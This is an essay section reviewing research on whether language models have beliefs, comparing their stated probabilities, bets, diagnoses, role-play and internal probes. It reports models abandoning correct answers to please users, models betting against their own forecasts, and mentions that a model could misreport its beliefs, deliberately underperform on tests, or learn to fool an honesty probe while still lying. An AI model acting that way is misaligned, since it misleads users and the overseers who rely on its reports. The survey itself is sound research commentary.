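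Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes the claim, whether or not it really believes anything. A programmer may need to know whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or Windows, because that predicts which commands it will use.

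Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into two parts. One is whether models represent the world internally, and they think the evidence for this is strong. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A second program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Researchers can also alter that activity as if a piece had changed colour, and see whether the model's next move changes to fit.

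Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the other part, whether models have stable dispositions to act. They consider models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of the planning that beliefs and desires involve.

Others doubt that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to these systems. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see models as more human than they are. One of his arguments was that a bare model only predicts sequences, so it doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was selected to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and in the process humans came to track the truth.

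Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "30%" has asserted nothing, so its bet can't contradict what it said. But an observer would still have much the same practical problem of working out whether the model's answer to one prompt predicts its answer to another. A thermometer doesn't assert anything either, and people still want to know whether its reading predicts when a pond will freeze.

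### Bets that contradict a forecast

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* introduced a test that pairs questions about a model's opinions with questions about what it would do. In one pair, the model answers whether all children should have to complete their education before starting work, and what it would do as a careers counsellor whose student is struggling to finish school. A mismatch between the two answers is hard to interpret, because a sensible counsellor might make an exception for one student. A model's forecasts are easier to compare with its choices than its opinions are.

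In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that all opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for a probability and by asking for a T or an F and comparing the probabilities the model gave to those two tokens. If T had a probability of 0.54 and F had 0.36, the model's confidence was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6.

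A separate prompt then told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet. The model should bet on Yes if its own forecast is higher than the market's probability, and on No if it is lower. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time. Some models, including the GPT models, often bet against their forecasts in more than half of cases.

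When the researchers changed the instructions about risk, each model mostly bet on the same sides as before, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90. The bets were therefore not random, though something other than the stated forecast was guiding them.

The market price may have caused some of the mismatch between the models' forecasts and their bets, since the models saw the price only when they had to bet, and an offer can change a bettor's opinion. But seeing the price should change which side a forecaster bets on only if it moves their estimate past the price. A forecaster at 30% who sees a price of 45% might move to 40%, and should still bet on No. Random error can't explain the worst results, because it would pull the share of matching bets towards 50%, not below it.

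The wording of the prompt may also influence the bets. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one worked example, a bet on Yes. If models tended to copy it, they would bet on Yes whatever they had forecast. An experimenter could check this by using an example that bets on No.

The models also had to decide how much to stake. When told to maximise the logarithm of their wealth, they should have used a rule called the Kelly criterion. If p is the bettor's probability for Yes and m is the market's lower probability, the best fraction of wealth to stake on Yes is

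(p − m)/(1 − m).

For p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, this is 18.3%. In a practice question about a fair coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked exactly the right amount, so they could do the arithmetic, even though one worked example in the prompt wrongly recommends a stake of $13.30 on No where the rule gives $40. Because of mistakes like this, the side a model chose is better evidence than the size of its bet.

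The prompts also stated that "no real money is being exchanged". If a human bet carelessly after reading that, her bets would give an observer little reason to doubt her forecasts. The same is true of a model, unless its makers have shown that it follows such instructions carefully in other cases.

### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided the problem of imaginary money by assuming nothing about a model's preferences. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and they ran each case five times. They asked the model in one prompt for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another, with a fresh context,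 to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

They first tested whether a choice contains information that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If the stated probability includes all the information the model has about who is ill, about 30% of each group should have the disease. If instead 18 of the 40 have it (45%) and 12 of the 60 do (20%), the model's choices contain information about who is ill that its stated probabilities leave out.

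All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but most failures were small. The researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and again from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 and 5% to 6% for the other models.

They also tested whether choices move in a consistent direction. As the stated probability of illness rises, a model should shift towards the choices that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly did this, six more were compatible with it, and Llama 4 failed on the fever task.

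Noise in the models' answers could explain the result of the first test, even if the models know no more than they say. A model asked the same question five times may answer 25%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 30%. If each number is a slightly inaccurate reading of one underlying estimate, then the choice is another reading of it. The choice can therefore add information to a stated answer even though both come from the same estimate, just as two imprecise thermometers measure a room's temperature better than one.

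Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass the tests. Models might also deliberately perform below their ability on some tests, which would make their mistakes misleading.

### Inferring one belief from sixteen outputs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every output of a model, including a stated probability, as an imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief. They then ask whether an observer who infers that belief from some of the model's outputs can predict the rest.

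They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on three tasks of 500 cases each. The first was to decide whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which one of them has a secret role. The third was to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

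For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, in different formats, and one asked for a plain decision. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule. Four of these gave a threshold, such as acting if the probability is above 20%. Four described how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other, and four offered a bet.

Smolin and Wilder matched these two rules so that they share a probability threshold. By the same rule that made Androvna's will worth making, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). If missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the case is real is above the same threshold. With r = 4, both thresholds are 20%.

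Suppose a model recommends testing a patient when the threshold is 5%, 10% or 20%, but not when it is 33%. An observer can infer that the model's credence that the patient has the disease is between 20% and 33%. The model should then answer about 25% when asked for a number, accept a bet on the disease at 4 to 1, and refuse one at 2 to 1. If such predictions hold for many patients, a single number per patient explains a large part of what the model does.

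Real outputs vary from one attempt to the next, so Smolin and Wilder fit a smooth curve instead of a sharp cut-off. In one version of their method, and leaving out any general bias towards acting, the curve is

odds of acting = (odds of the belief ÷ odds of the threshold)^β,

where β measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief. The table shows the result for a credence of 25% and an invented β of 3.

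| Threshold in the prompt | Chance that the model acts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 33% | 23% |

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. In each test case, they inferred a belief from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. For these models, a single numerical probability provided over 90% of the predictive value of all the other outputs together. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate on a task or a type of rule that hadn't been used to fit the curves.

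Weaker models were much harder to predict. Many also needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, so the wording of a choice affected them more.

This is the best evidence so far that some models have at least quasi-beliefs about particular cases. But 12 of the 13 decisions came with a rule for when to act. If a model reports 25% and recommends a test because its instructions say to act above 20%, that recommendation may reveal its estimate, but not whether it would choose the test without the rule. The high scores therefore show that a capable model uses much the same estimate when it reports a probability and when it applies someone else's rule. The one decision without a rule is closer to ordinary conduct, as are the diagnoses that Yamin and colleagues asked for. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still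 deny that models believe anything.

### Do more capable models match their words better?

Pal and colleagues found frequent mismatches, while Smolin and Wilder found close agreement in the best models. One explanation is that models improved. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026, does far better on most tests. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation, because they gave weak and strong models the same prompts and agreement generally rose with capability.

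The tasks differed too. A patient's record or a Werewolf transcript gives a model plenty of evidence, so two separate readings of it should lead to similar estimates. A question about a company's revenue in 2027 gives the model almost none, so its forecast and its bet may depend on two unrelated guesses. Repeating the Metaculus bets with the newest models would help separate the two explanations.

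Capability doesn't explain everything. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose that 40% of patients exercise, and that a model gives a 10% risk of diabetes for those who do and 20% for those who don't. For a patient whose exercise habits aren't specified, it should give 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and none was consistently the best. A model can therefore act on the probabilities it states even if they are inconsistent.

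Later training also affects how consistent a model's answers are. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same clear question several times, but models retrained on a narrow task often do, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. Researchers often retrain models this way to study a particular fault, so the contradictions may come from the retraining and reveal little about ordinary models.

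### Role-play and separate conversations

A model asked to speak as a medieval doctor will recommend bleeding a patient with a fever. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder asks whether a model is better understood as a platform that simulates many agents with different beliefs, or as one agent that has its own beliefs while playing different roles. On the first view, two contradictory outputs may be no more puzzling than a disagreement between two characters in a novel.

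Van Leeuwen's friend Chris stopped playing magical kingdoms when his boot really was stuck in the mud, and an observer can check whether the model leaves its role in a similar way. Suppose the user interrupts the scene to write that his son has actually cut his arm. If the model gives modern first-aid advice, then modern medicine was available to it all along and began to guide its answers when the setting changed, as a belief would. If it recommends leeches, it may only have failed to detect that the game had stopped. The test is imperfect because developers can train a model to leave a role whenever someone mentions an injury.

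Even when it isn't given a role, a model may reach different conclusions in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per task. After each piece, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Answers from another conversation helped predict what a model would do, but answers from the same conversation usually helped more.

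This fits Chalmers's view that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation, not to the model as a whole. A forecast and a bet that disagree could also be understood as coming from two such entities, which may be like two doctors who went to the same medical school and saw the same patient on different days.

Separate conversations are still useful because, in a single conversation, the model can read its forecast and copy it into the bet. Agreement across two conversations is therefore better evidence than agreement within one that both outputs come from a stable estimate. People are harder to study this way because they remember earlier questions, as Nancy would remember being asked about her son a minute ago.

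A model can also give consistent answers without holding any settled belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of twenty questions in which a model must secretly choose an item from a list and answer yes or no. A person who has chosen a giraffe has it in mind throughout, but a model could make each answer fit the earlier ones without ever settling on an animal. An observer who checked only for contradictions would see nothing wrong.

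### Answers that please the user

Training on people's ratings can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. Pal and colleagues measured this by objecting to models' answers, for example with "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recording whether the models changed them. GPT-4o kept 55% of its correct answers and 33% of its wrong ones on difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 24% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones on short factual questions.

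When a model gives way this often, a single instance doesn't show that it had doubted its answer. A more useful test is whether it gives way less often when it was more confident. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the share of answers a model kept always rose with its confidence. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered more questions correctly than either, averaged only 0.44. Confidence clearly affected the GPT models' behaviour, though the wish to agree, or something that works like one, often overrode it.

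Llama 3.1 scored −0.89 on the short factual questions when the researchers measured confidence from its token probabilities, meaning that the more confident it seemed in an answer, the more likely it was to abandon it. But it got only 9% of those questions right, so its apparent confidence may have meant very little there.

An observer can reduce the problem by asking the model the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions. If the model tells each user they are right, it is fitting its answer to what it can infer about them, much as a quiz contestant gives the answer the judges are expected to accept. If it gives both users the same unwelcome answer, its training to please does not explain that answer well.

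### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that this sentence is absurd to assert, though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert, so the speaker takes back in the second half what they conveyed in the first. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences to test whether Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven other language models, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, connect assertion with belief.

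The models judged 200 of these sentences, each attributed to a character called Robin. Taken together, the models rated them as making less sense than ordinary remarks and more sense than flat contradictions, as people do. The models accepted the sentences more often when told that a teacher had asked Robin to read the first half from a worksheet and add her own comment. The share of answers accepting the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences.

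Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations and asked what Robin would probably say in each. Separately, they told the models what Robin had said and asked which situations she might be in. The two sets of answers should agree. If a model answers that Robin would never say something in a situation, it shouldn't name that situation when told that she said it.

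In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but still doesn't believe it, like a visitor who has read the engineers' report on a glass walkway and expects the glass to break. Most models judged that such a person would say the walkway was unsafe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when told that Robin had said this, many accepted that she might be in that situation. Where this kind of mistake was possible, the models in each family made it 2% to 34% of the time without reasoning and 27% to 58% of the time with reasoning.

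The written reasoning suggests why, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and that larger models might do better.

The experiment is about Robin, so it doesn't test whether the models have beliefs of their own. But it gives a reason for caution when a model outputs "I believe it is raining" after "It is raining." Text written by people almost always follows this pattern, and a model could reproduce it without using any estimate of the weather. A model's statements about its own beliefs may therefore agree with its assertions even if they give an observer no further evidence.

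### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model, and recommend examining its internal activity. Researchers can record every number that a model computes while it processes a sentence, which no one can do with a human brain. They can then train a separate program, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what a probe finds belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

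- Accuracy: it should usually be right about settled facts that the model had every chance to learn.
- Coherence: it should treat "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" alike, and should reverse when the sentence is negated.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers, job applicants and other subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in deciding what to output.

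Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, shows why accuracy isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a probe on true and false sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. It was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had been detecting something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

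Collin Burns and colleagues had built a probe that needed no labels. It searched for a pattern that behaved coherently, for instance by giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one. This probe also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded sentences with negations. They pointed out that many properties other than truth are just as coherent. For example, whether most Westerners believe a sentence also tends to reverse when someone adds "not" to it.

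Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made progress on the fourth condition by altering the activity that seemed to represent truth and checking whether the model's answers to true-or-false questions changed. But they found different patterns for positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

Pal and colleagues intervened in a similar way in 2025. They found a pattern that distinguished cases where a model kept its answer from cases where it gave way, and added that pattern to the model's activity. On the science questions, Mistral's score for defending its confident answers rose from −0.47 to 0.46, and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. They take this as evidence that the models represent confidence internally. But because they selected the pattern by whether the model kept its answer, it could equally be a pattern for standing firm that only partly depends on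 confidence.

What a probe measures was still an open question in 2026. Yamin and colleagues note that most probes learn from sentences people have already labelled, so it is hard to treat their readings as the model's own beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the danger with Othello, where a probe that had learned the rules could work out the position from a record of the moves, even if the model had never represented the board. For this reason, researchers also alter the model's internal activity.

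The same approach could be combined with Smolin and Wilder's. Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease. A researcher alters one internal pattern, and the model now gives a 40% chance, recommends a test at the 33% threshold and accepts a bet at 2 to 1. If its answers about other patients and other subjects stayed the same, these changes together would be much better evidence of a belief about the patient than a probe's reading, a stated probability or a bet on its own.

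Internal activity is a third kind of evidence, but it isn't independent of the other two, because researchers decide that a pattern represents belief partly from its effects on the model's answers and choices. Its main advantage is that the model has no obvious opportunity to stage it, which was also the advantage of the easy memory test over Colin's year in bed. Developers could remove this advantage by rewarding a model in training for activity that a probe classifies as honest. The model might then learn to produce that activity while still giving users the same false answers.
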